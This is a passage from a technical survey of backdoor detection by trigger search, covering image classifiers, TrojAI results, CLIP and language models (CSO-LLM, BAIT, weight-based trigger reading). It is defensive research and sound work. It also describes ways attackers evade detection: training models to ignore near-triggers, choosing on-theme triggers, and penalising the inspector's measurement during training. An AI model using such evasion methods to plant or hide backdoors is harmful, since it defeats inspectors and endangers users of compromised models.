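The simplest strategy is to draw candidates at random, test each on a random sample of images, and return one whose measured success rate reaches the cut-off. The chance of failure is at most

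(1 − ρ)^L + 2L·exp(−2rη²)

Here ρ is the share of candidates that work, L is the number of candidates drawn, r is the number of images used to test each one, and η is the smallest distance between any candidate's true success rate and the cut-off. The term (1 − ρ)^L is the chance that no drawn candidate works. The rest of the formula bounds the chance that sampling error puts any drawn candidate on the wrong side of the cut-off.

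Suppose one candidate in 1,000 works, the cut-off is 85%, and every candidate's true rate is either at least 95% or at most 75%. Then ρ is 0.001 and η is 0.1. For a failure rate of at most 5%, the inspector can allow 2.5% for each part of the formula:

1. She needs ln(40)/0.001 candidates, which rounds up to 3,689.
2. She needs ln(4 × 3,689/0.05)/(2 × 0.1²) images for each, which rounds up to 630.
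3. The total is 3,689 × 630, or about 2.3 million queries.

The factor L in the formula accounts for selecting among many candidates. Testing a single candidate to the same standard would take 220 images, and testing 3,689 candidates takes roughly three times as many.

The gap η makes a bigger difference. With a 95% cut-off, it can't exceed 0.05, because no success rate is above 100%. At 0.05, each candidate needs 2,520 images, and the total rises to 9.3 million queries. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, because an inspector could drop most bad candidates after a few images.

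Hwang and Seok assume fresh images for each candidate, but the proof also works if the inspector uses the same 630 images for all of them, because she draws the candidates without looking at earlier results. The bound doesn't apply to DeBackdoor, which uses earlier results to choose new candidates.

To protect such a search, she could use enough images to measure every trigger in the template accurately at once. A 32×32 image can hold about 55 million black-and-white 4×4 patches, counting every pattern in every position. By the same kind of calculation, 1,076 images are enough to keep all their measured success rates within 10 percentage points of the true ones, with 95% confidence. This guarantee holds however the search chooses its candidates, but it requires over 30 times as many images as DeBackdoor uses.

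Random guessing takes too many queries when working triggers are rare. If only one candidate in a million works, the bound in the original example rises to 3.6 billion queries. A practical search therefore has to use the results from failed candidates to choose the next ones.

### Why success rates don't settle the number of queries

How much a searcher can learn from a failed trigger depends on how the model responds to it. Hwang and Seok show this with two artificial families of models, called FAST and SLOW. The searcher knows every model in the family but not which one she has been given. Each model has exactly one working trigger, so finding it is equivalent to identifying the model.

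Every candidate has the same success rate on corresponding models in the two families, and every query returns each label for the same number of models in both. The families differ only in which models return which non-target label.

In the version with 24 possible models, the hard part is telling 16 of them apart, which is like guessing a number from 0 to 15. In FAST, the label returned for a failed trigger reveals one binary digit of the number. The possibilities fall from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1, so four queries are enough. In SLOW, most queries do little more than test for one particular number. In the worst case, the possibilities fall from 16 to 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which takes seven queries.

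The table gives the number of queries that the best possible strategy needs to guarantee success. The last row follows from the general formulas.

| Possible models | FAST | SLOW | Either family, with yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 3,072 | 11 | 1,023 | 3,071 |

With H possible models, FAST needs log₂(2H/3) queries and SLOW needs H/3 − 1, for H of at least 12. SLOW still needs far more queries than FAST when some failures are accepted. With 3,072 models and a 50% chance of failure, FAST needs at least 10 queries and SLOW at least 511.

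The last column covers a searcher who learns only whether the model returned the target label. The difference between the families then disappears, because a failed trigger rules out just one model. She may need a query for every candidate model but one. In principle, the labels that label-only detectors such as AEVA receive can therefore be much more informative than a yes or no.

### How far the result applies to real backdoors

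Hwang and Seok checked that neural networks can behave like the models in these families. They trained 168 CIFAR-10 classifiers, one for each model in both families at sizes 12, 24 and 48. The candidates were black-and-white 4×4 patterns in the bottom right corner. They trained each classifier to return the prescribed label for every candidate, including those that were supposed to fail.

All 6,048 responses on the test image matched the theory. In each classifier, the intended trigger succeeded on more than 99.9% of 9,000 other images, and no other trigger reached 90%. The classifiers' accuracy on clean images was at least 94.5%, compared with 95.1% for the model they started from. The query counts in the table therefore hold exactly for these trained networks.

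This proves that an inspector can't work out how hard a search is from success rates alone, but not that ordinary backdoors resemble SLOW. An attacker would have to deliberately train the responses to failed triggers, and a real inspector has no list of possible models to eliminate. Most backdoored networks also respond to many triggers besides the attacker's, and an inspector can use class probabilities to tell that a failed trigger came close to working.

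Hwang and Seok ran a more realistic experiment, planting nine-pixel triggers in 24 sets of CIFAR-10 classifiers with three attacks. The ordinary BadNets attack adds only triggered images with the false label to the training data. GRASP also adds correctly labelled images with noise on the trigger's pixels. BELT+ also adds correctly labelled images with one of the trigger's nine pixels missing. The extra images in GRASP and BELT+ teach a model to ignore patterns that nearly match the trigger.

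The search looked for a set of white pixels within an 8×8 region. It changed one pixel at a time, used earlier results to estimate which changes tended to help, and occasionally tried a new random pattern. Testing each candidate took 96 queries. The researchers then measured the best candidate's success rate on 8,520 unused images and counted it as working if the rate was at least 90%. The table gives the share of each attack's 120 runs that succeeded when the search had access to the predicted labels.

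| Queries | Candidates tried | BadNets | GRASP | BELT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 16 | 10.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 8,192 | 85 | 37.5% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 32,768 | 341 | 89.2% | 7.5% | 0% |

Against BadNets, at least one of 16 random patterns worked in about a tenth of the runs, which suggests that nearly one random pattern in 100 works. Working triggers are fairly common in an ordinary backdoored model, at least within the right small region. Yes-or-no answers gave almost the same results as labels, so this search made little use of the extra information in labels.

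GRASP and BELT+ are more worrying for an inspector. These models can still contain a trigger with a high success rate, as DeBackdoor assumes, but a search that improves a trigger step by step gets little guidance if triggers close to the real one don't work. The experiment doesn't show that DeBackdoor would fail, since DeBackdoor uses probabilities and tries about 30 times as many candidates as the experiment's search did. The experiment's search also had two advantages that an inspector would lack, since it was given the target label and the researchers had developed it on the same models.

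Some backdoors cannot be detected efficiently, however many images or queries the search uses, if a statistical problem called sparse PCA is as hard as researchers believe. Under that assumption, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proved that an attacker can backdoor a pre-trained image classifier so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a slightly noisy clean copy, even with full access to the parameters. The result builds on a 2022 proof for simple one-layer networks.

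## Trigger search in other models: TrojAI, CLIP and language models

Trigger search began with image classifiers, but inspectors may also receive models that locate objects in a picture, match pictures with text, or write text. TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, is the broadest test of whether the method works on other kinds of model. The K-Arm results come from its first four rounds, which all involved image classifiers.

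### TrojAI's hidden test sets

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the TrojAI programme's final report, describes rounds of testing between 2020 and 2024. The organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from networks with only a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

In a typical round, teams received a training set of models and were told which ones had backdoors. They never saw the test models. Each team submitted its detector as a packaged program, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran it on machines with no network connection. Teams could submit about twice a day and see their scores, so they could gradually tune a detector to the test models. The organisers kept a third set of models, the holdout, to measure this overfitting.

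The first round came with 1,000 example models, and the April 2024 round on language models came with 12. In some rounds, teams received only one clean model and one backdoored model. A developer with a single suspect model is in a similar position, but without even those two examples. Clean inputs were also scarce, as in the K-Arm tests.

Many of the triggers worked only on one source class, in one part of the picture or in one colour. To teach a model these restrictions, the organisers also trained it on correctly labelled images with the trigger on the wrong class, in the wrong place or in the wrong colour. A model could contain up to four triggers.

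The organisers first scored detectors by cross-entropy, based on the probability each detector gave that a model had a backdoor. Lower is better, and a detector that assigns a 50% probability to every model scores 0.69. In August 2020, one team's detector ranked the models fairly well, with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.71, but its cross-entropy was 6.19 because it assigned high probabilities to the wrong answer for some of them. Teams spent so much time adjusting their probabilities that the organisers made AUC the main score.

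### Trigger inversion in 17 rounds

Reese and colleagues list results for trigger inversion in 17 rounds. The table shows the best team's AUC in each.

| Task | Rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.91, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.86 |
| Sentiment of a text | 2 | 0.95, 0.94 |
| Other text tasks, such as answering questions | 3 | 0.92, 0.92, 0.92 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.96, 0.93 |
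| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 2 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Android malware and network traffic | 2 | 0.99, 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

The table probably makes trigger inversion look better than it is, because it covers rounds in which the method performed acceptably and omits eight of the programme's 25 detection rounds. Scores also varied widely between teams. In three of the image rounds, Purdue University's detector scored between 0.90 and 0.92, while Indiana University's scored between 0.61 and 0.71.

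Some entries are not trigger searches in the usual sense. SRI International, a research institute, achieved both perfect scores on reinforcement-learning agents, which had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. Its team says it measured how strongly each part of an agent's view affects the agent's choice of action, then trained a classifier on those measurements. Nearby lava counts against moving forward in a clean agent but may not in a backdoored one. The team acknowledges that this method does not explicitly reconstruct a trigger.

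Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competition, especially as models grew. The main alternative, statistical analysis of a model's weights, worked best on small models and needed reference models for comparison.

### What a new task requires

A trigger search may have to change a lot for object detectors, which draw many boxes on a picture and label each one. A trigger can change a label, delete a box, move it or add a false one, so a search needs a target box as well as a target label. Existing image scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, but the time limit in one round was ten minutes.

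The Purdue team's method, ODSCAN, starts by pushing every box towards the target label for a few steps. It then continues with only the boxes that respond most, and restricts the trigger to a polygon. This reduced the time to a few hundred seconds. ODSCAN was right on 94% of 594 models, compared with 61% for adapted image scanners.

Even in clean object detectors, some patches succeed more than half the time, and the search often recovered real triggers with success rates of only 50% to 70%. A cut-off like DeBackdoor's 95% would not have worked here, so ODSCAN also checks the model's confidence in individual boxes.

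TIJO, an SRI method, detects backdoors in models that answer questions about pictures. The attacker splits the trigger in two, so that the backdoor activates only if the picture contains a certain patch and the question contains a certain word. TIJO searches for both halves at once, and it looks for the patch in the numerical features that the model computes for each object in the picture, rather than in the pixels. On a public set of such models, this raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.92.

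A recovered trigger may also be hard for a person to interpret. One of the programme's test teams built FEUD, which passes a recovered pattern through an image generator to make it more recognisable. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. With FEUD's pictures, 92% recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognised a texture of elephant skin, which is less than random guessing would give.

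Reese and colleagues say that trigger inversion assumes a trigger that stays the same and has a small effect on the network's internal features. Complex triggers, varying triggers or several triggers for one label can break that assumption. The search also needs a lot of computing and careful tuning. The programme's detectors worked well on new network designs but were extremely sensitive to training details that an inspector usually doesn't know, such as the learning rate.

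### CLIP-Inspector: a search with unrelated pictures

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each label and choosing the closest match. A company can adapt CLIP with little compute by using prompt tuning. The trainer leaves the large networks that process pictures and text unchanged, and trains only a small network that adjusts the label texts to suit each picture.

A dishonest trainer can put the backdoor in that small network. A faint pattern then barely changes how CLIP represents the picture, but it shifts the label texts so far that the attacker's label becomes the closest match. A detector that looks for odd picture features, such as FeatureRE, would find little.

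*CLIP-Inspector* uses gradients to search for a trigger for each candidate label:

1. Start from random noise that changes each pixel value by at most 4/255.
2. Add the noise to 32 unrelated pictures and compute the target label's average margin.
3. Adjust the noise to raise that margin, and trim any change that exceeds the limit.
4. Repeat with new batches until the search has used all 1,000 pictures once.
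5. Measure how often the result works on separate pictures, and record the average loss, which is the negative of the margin, during the search.

A backdoored label should have a high success rate and a low loss. The method converts each to a standard score across the labels, subtracts the loss score from the success-rate score, and standardises the result again. It flags the model if any label is at least 2 standard deviations above the mean.

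The test covered ten datasets, with one clean model and four backdoored models for each. *CLIP-Inspector* classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, or 94%. Flagging every model would have scored 80%, so the AUROC of 0.973 is better evidence than the accuracy. Pixel Backdoor, a method that adjusts individual pixels, reached an AUROC of 0.687 on the same models. The three errors involved datasets of aircraft types, textures and satellite images, whose labels are hard for CLIP to distinguish even without a backdoor.

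As with Neural Cleanse, a fixed threshold of 2 becomes too low as the number of labels grows. With 50 normally distributed scores, it would wrongly flag about 68% of clean models. But the method flagged only one clean model out of ten, perhaps because a rule in the paper's appendix treats a label's score as invalid if the recovered trigger works on fewer than half of the pictures.

That rule affects the result of another experiment, in which the attacker trained the model to ignore noisy copies of the trigger. The paper counts eight of ten such backdoors as detected and excludes one model because its recovered trigger worked only 31% of the time. But the trigger recovered from the texture model worked only 32% of the time, so a consistent count would be seven. The attacker's training also reduced the original trigger's success rate from 99% to 64%.

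These experiments compare proxies directly, unlike the DeBackdoor experiments. With the same pictures and number of steps, triggers found using the margin worked 91% of the time for the attacker's label, compared with 81% for cross-entropy and 78% for the target label's score alone. The comparison covers one attack on four datasets, and the search was very short, so the gap might shrink with more steps.

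Searching with unrelated pictures made the recovered triggers slightly less effective. They worked 95.3% of the time, compared with 98.6% when the search used pictures from the model's own domain. Most of the drop came from a few datasets, and the largest was from 99% to 84% on pictures of human actions. The paper does not report how detection accuracy changed. The planted triggers also worked well on unfamiliar pictures, so a backdoor that activated only on pictures from the model's own domain would be a harder test.

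The inspector can also use the trigger to repair the model, by adding it to correctly labelled pictures and training the model a little more on them. This cut the attacks' average success rate from 84% to 6% without reducing accuracy on clean pictures. Further training on clean pictures alone left the success rate at 65%.

Scanning 50 labels takes less than an hour on an A100 graphics processor, and the attacker's label was always among those 50. Someone inspecting a model with 1,000 labels would have to search them all, which could take up to 20 hours at the same speed.

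### Why text is harder to search

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An inspector can make a pixel slightly brighter, but she can't make "dog" slightly more like "cat" and still have a word. The model converts each token to a list of numbers, called an embedding, and she can compute gradients for these numbers. But a small change to the embedding of "dog" usually gives numbers that don't match any token.

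Two detectors from the Purdue team, PICCOLO and DBS, deal with this by searching over mixtures of tokens. Suppose the list contains only three tokens, and the search has given them scores of 2, 1 and 0. A softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the search feeds the model the weighted average of the three embeddings. The search can adjust the scores smoothly, but nobody could type the resulting blend. DBS therefore gradually lowers the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.2, the weights are 0.993, 0.007 and almost 0, so the blend is nearly a real token. Starting at a low temperature would make the search get stuck on the first token to score highest.

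PICCOLO finds words that are likely to belong to the trigger, without trying to recover the exact phrase, and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. Reese and colleagues report an AUC of around 0.9 for PICCOLO on 3,839 models.

The number of possible phrases is also enormous. With a list of 150,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 quadrillion sequences of three.

Ordinary words can also look like triggers. Adding "magnificent" to a bad film review pushes any sentiment classifier towards "positive", with or without a backdoor. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to classify film reviews and planted a backdoor that made it answer "positive" whenever the phrase "Tell me seriously" appeared. They ranked about 30,000 tokens by the average margin each produced for "positive". The top three were "Effective", "eficient" and "adept", while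 the trigger word "seriously" came 830th.

Comparing margins would also have led an inspector to conclude, wrongly, that the attacker's target was "negative". The best single token for "negative" was "bland", with an average margin of −0.06, while the best for "positive" reached only −0.24.

### Growing a trigger one token at a time

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, describes an earlier method that excludes misleading words in two ways. The method works as follows for each label.

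1. Ask the original model, before anyone fine-tuned it, to classify each token by itself. Remove tokens that it considers clearly positive or clearly negative. In the main experiment this removed 3,088 positive and 3,028 negative tokens.
2. Score each remaining token on clean reviews from the other class, and keep the best 20.
3. Add every remaining token to each of those 20, try the different orders, and keep the best 20 pairs.
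4. Do the same again to get sequences of three.

The score, for which lower is better, is

−(average margin) + λ·(similarity to the target class)

The similarity is the average cosine similarity between the model's internal features for the candidate phrase and for clean reviews of the target class. A word like "delightful" resembles a positive review, so it gets a penalty even if the first step missed it. Li and colleagues set λ to 40.

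To decide whether the model has a backdoor, they take the five best phrases for each label and average the share of reviews that the phrases push to the wrong label and the margin on those reviews. They flag a label if both averages are much higher than the other label's.

The experiment used five clean and five backdoored copies of Flan-T5-small, a small language model, and 50 clean reviews per class. "Seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in every backdoored model. "Tell me seriously" was the best three-token sequence in one backdoored model and came second to "Overall some treat" in another. The two detection numbers separated all the backdoored models from the clean ones. But the test was small and used a single trigger, and the paper gives no threshold for classifying a new model.

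Growing a phrase this way works only if part of the trigger has some effect on its own. If "seriously" did nothing without "Tell me", the search would probably discard it in the first round. An attacker could try to train the model to ignore incomplete triggers, much as BELT+ does for images.

### CSO-LLM: penalising the direction of change

*CSO-LLM* replaces the similarity penalty with a more precise one, which compares two directions in the model's feature space. The first direction runs from the features of a negative review to those of a positive one. The second runs from the features of the same negative review to its features after the candidate phrase is added. The penalty is the cosine similarity of the two directions, averaged over many pairs of reviews. The word "effective" makes a negative review look more like a real positive one, so its penalty is high. A trigger changes the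 answer by moving the features in a different direction, so its penalty is lower.

In the earlier example, "Effective" had an average margin of −0.241 and a similarity of 0.327. For "seriously", the numbers were −0.798 and 0.100. With λ = 50, the scores are:

- "Effective": 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6
- "seriously": 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8

The word "seriously" rises from 830th place to second, and "Effective" falls from first to 2,354th. Some of the other published ranks don't follow from the published scores. For example, "MUST" has a better score than "infectious" but a worse rank. The improvement for "seriously" is far too large for these inconsistencies to matter.

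Li and colleagues use the penalty only to choose phrases, and their detection test uses only the margin. With two labels, where outlier tests fail, the test flags the model if the best phrases have an average margin above 0.9. With five or more labels, it uses MM-BD's test of whether the highest score is improbably high.

One version of the method searches real tokens and can recover the trigger. The other searches embeddings by gradient descent, which is faster but doesn't produce a readable phrase. Both need access to the model's internal features, so neither works through an ordinary web interface.

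The tests used four models, from Flan-T5-small to Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. The triggers were the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously" and the single token "mb". The search used 50 clean samples. The table adds up the results for Qwen3-4B on questions from seven topics and Flan-T5-small on film reviews. A detection counts only if the method also named the attacker's label.

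| Method | Seven topics: backdoors detected, of 40 | Seven topics: clean models flagged, of 10 | Film reviews: backdoors detected, of 80 | Film reviews: clean models flagged, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, token search | 38 | 1 | 77 | 0 |
| CSO-LLM, embedding search | 35 | 2 | 71 | 1 |
| PICCOLO | 1 | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| DBS | 15 | 9 | 21 | 7 |
| CLIBE, which searches internal features | 3 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
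| Token search without the penalty | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The last row is the most informative because it differs from the first only in lacking the penalty. Without the penalty, the search found ordinary words with strong effects in every model, so it flagged every model as backdoored. The comparison with PICCOLO and DBS is less certain, since competing researchers ran both methods, and both had done much better in TrojAI.

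The token search also recovered the triggers themselves. On the seven-topic models, it found the trigger "mb" every time and 55 of the 60 tokens in the copies of "Tell me seriously", while DBS found one of those 60.

This accuracy takes a lot of computing time. For phrases of up to three tokens, the search scores about 5.9 million candidates per label, built from a list of 58,000 English tokens. That is a tiny fraction of the 195 trillion possible three-token sequences, but the search still took 23 hours on an A100 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and two labels, compared with 20 minutes for the embedding search.

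To choose λ and the layer to measure, Li and colleagues make 20 copies of the suspect model. They fine-tune ten on clean data, plant a known trigger in the other ten, and keep the settings that best separate the two groups. This calibrates the detector without reference models, but if the suspect model already has a backdoor, the ten "clean" copies probably have it too, and the procedure would count a correct detection in them as a false alarm.

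An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that naturally suggests the target label. The token search still caught all ten models with the trigger "magnificent", but it missed all ten with "fabulous magnificent". Li and colleagues point out that other positive words often activate such a backdoor, and that a filter that removes out-of-place words from incoming text defeats it. The filter helps anyone who runs it, but the model would still have passed the inspection.

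### Models that write free text

*CSO-LLM* and its predecessor treat a language model as a classifier with a fixed list of answers. Li and colleagues leave free text to future work and call it the most challenging version of the problem. A chatbot has no list of target labels to go through, because the attacker's target could be any sentence, or just a change in behaviour. Direct trigger searches have done badly in this setting. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that gradient-based recovery in a Trojan Detection Challenge on language models had a recall of about 0.16, about the same as random sentences.

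BAIT, another Purdue method, searches for the attacker's target sentence instead of the trigger. Suppose a backdoored model answers any triggered prompt with "Michael! He is the best!" Training on that sentence makes each word in it likely to follow the one before. If the inspector starts the answer to an ordinary prompt with "Michael", the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token as the first word, follows the most likely continuations over a set of clean prompts, and flags the model if one continuation is very likely regardless of the prompt.

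Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 for BAIT on 125 models, compared with 0.61 for adapted trigger searches. Three of the 125 were OpenAI models that the team had fine-tuned through the company's service, without access to the weights.

BAIT also had a perfect AUC in the TrojAI round on language models, but that round had only 12 test models and turned out to be easy. The models had memorised the exact trigger phrases they were trained on. Given the word "mercury", one model always continued with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. SRI's team also got a perfect score by looking for phrases whose beginning made their ending unusually predictable.

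The same detectors did worse when the backdoors were less reliable. The organisers tested the four best on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. All four had ranked the original test models perfectly, but on these 12 the worst did about as well as guessing.

For later models, the organisers planted backdoors without a fixed target sentence. A triggered model answered the question correctly and then advertised a fictional product, often one it made up to suit the question. BAIT depends on a repeated sentence, so it would probably work poorly on these models. That helps explain why Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem despite the perfect scores in their table.

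Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner (2026) exploits memorisation in another way. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it gets the model to reproduce examples from its poisoned training data, looks for recurring pieces of text, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and attention. Its evaluation covered mainly fixed triggers, in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* credits the best scanner of this kind, probably the same one, with detecting 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm.

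Memorisation helps less when the trigger is a theme instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only the sampling step, with texts of 30 tokens, so the full scanner might do better.

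As with images, the inspector may not need to find the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also made backdoored language models produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

All these searches have to run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that works without running it. The inspector needs the suspect model's weights, the base model it came from, and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that base model.

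1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed.
2. For every token on the list, measure how strongly the changes in the early layers act on it.
3. Compare each token's result with its results in the clean fine-tuned models, and express the difference in standard deviations.
4. Discard punctuation and short fragments, and report the token with the highest score.

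The third step is essential because any fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens. Without this step, the token rankings of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

In one example, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested across two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. An inspector would still have to guess the rest of the phrase and run the model to confirm it.

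The method finds a trace of the backdoor, not the mechanism behind it. Restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the trigger working 97% of the time. An attacker can also hide the trace by adding the inspector's measurement to the training loss as a penalty. This reduced recovery to zero, while the trigger still worked every time and accuracy on clean prompts was unchanged.
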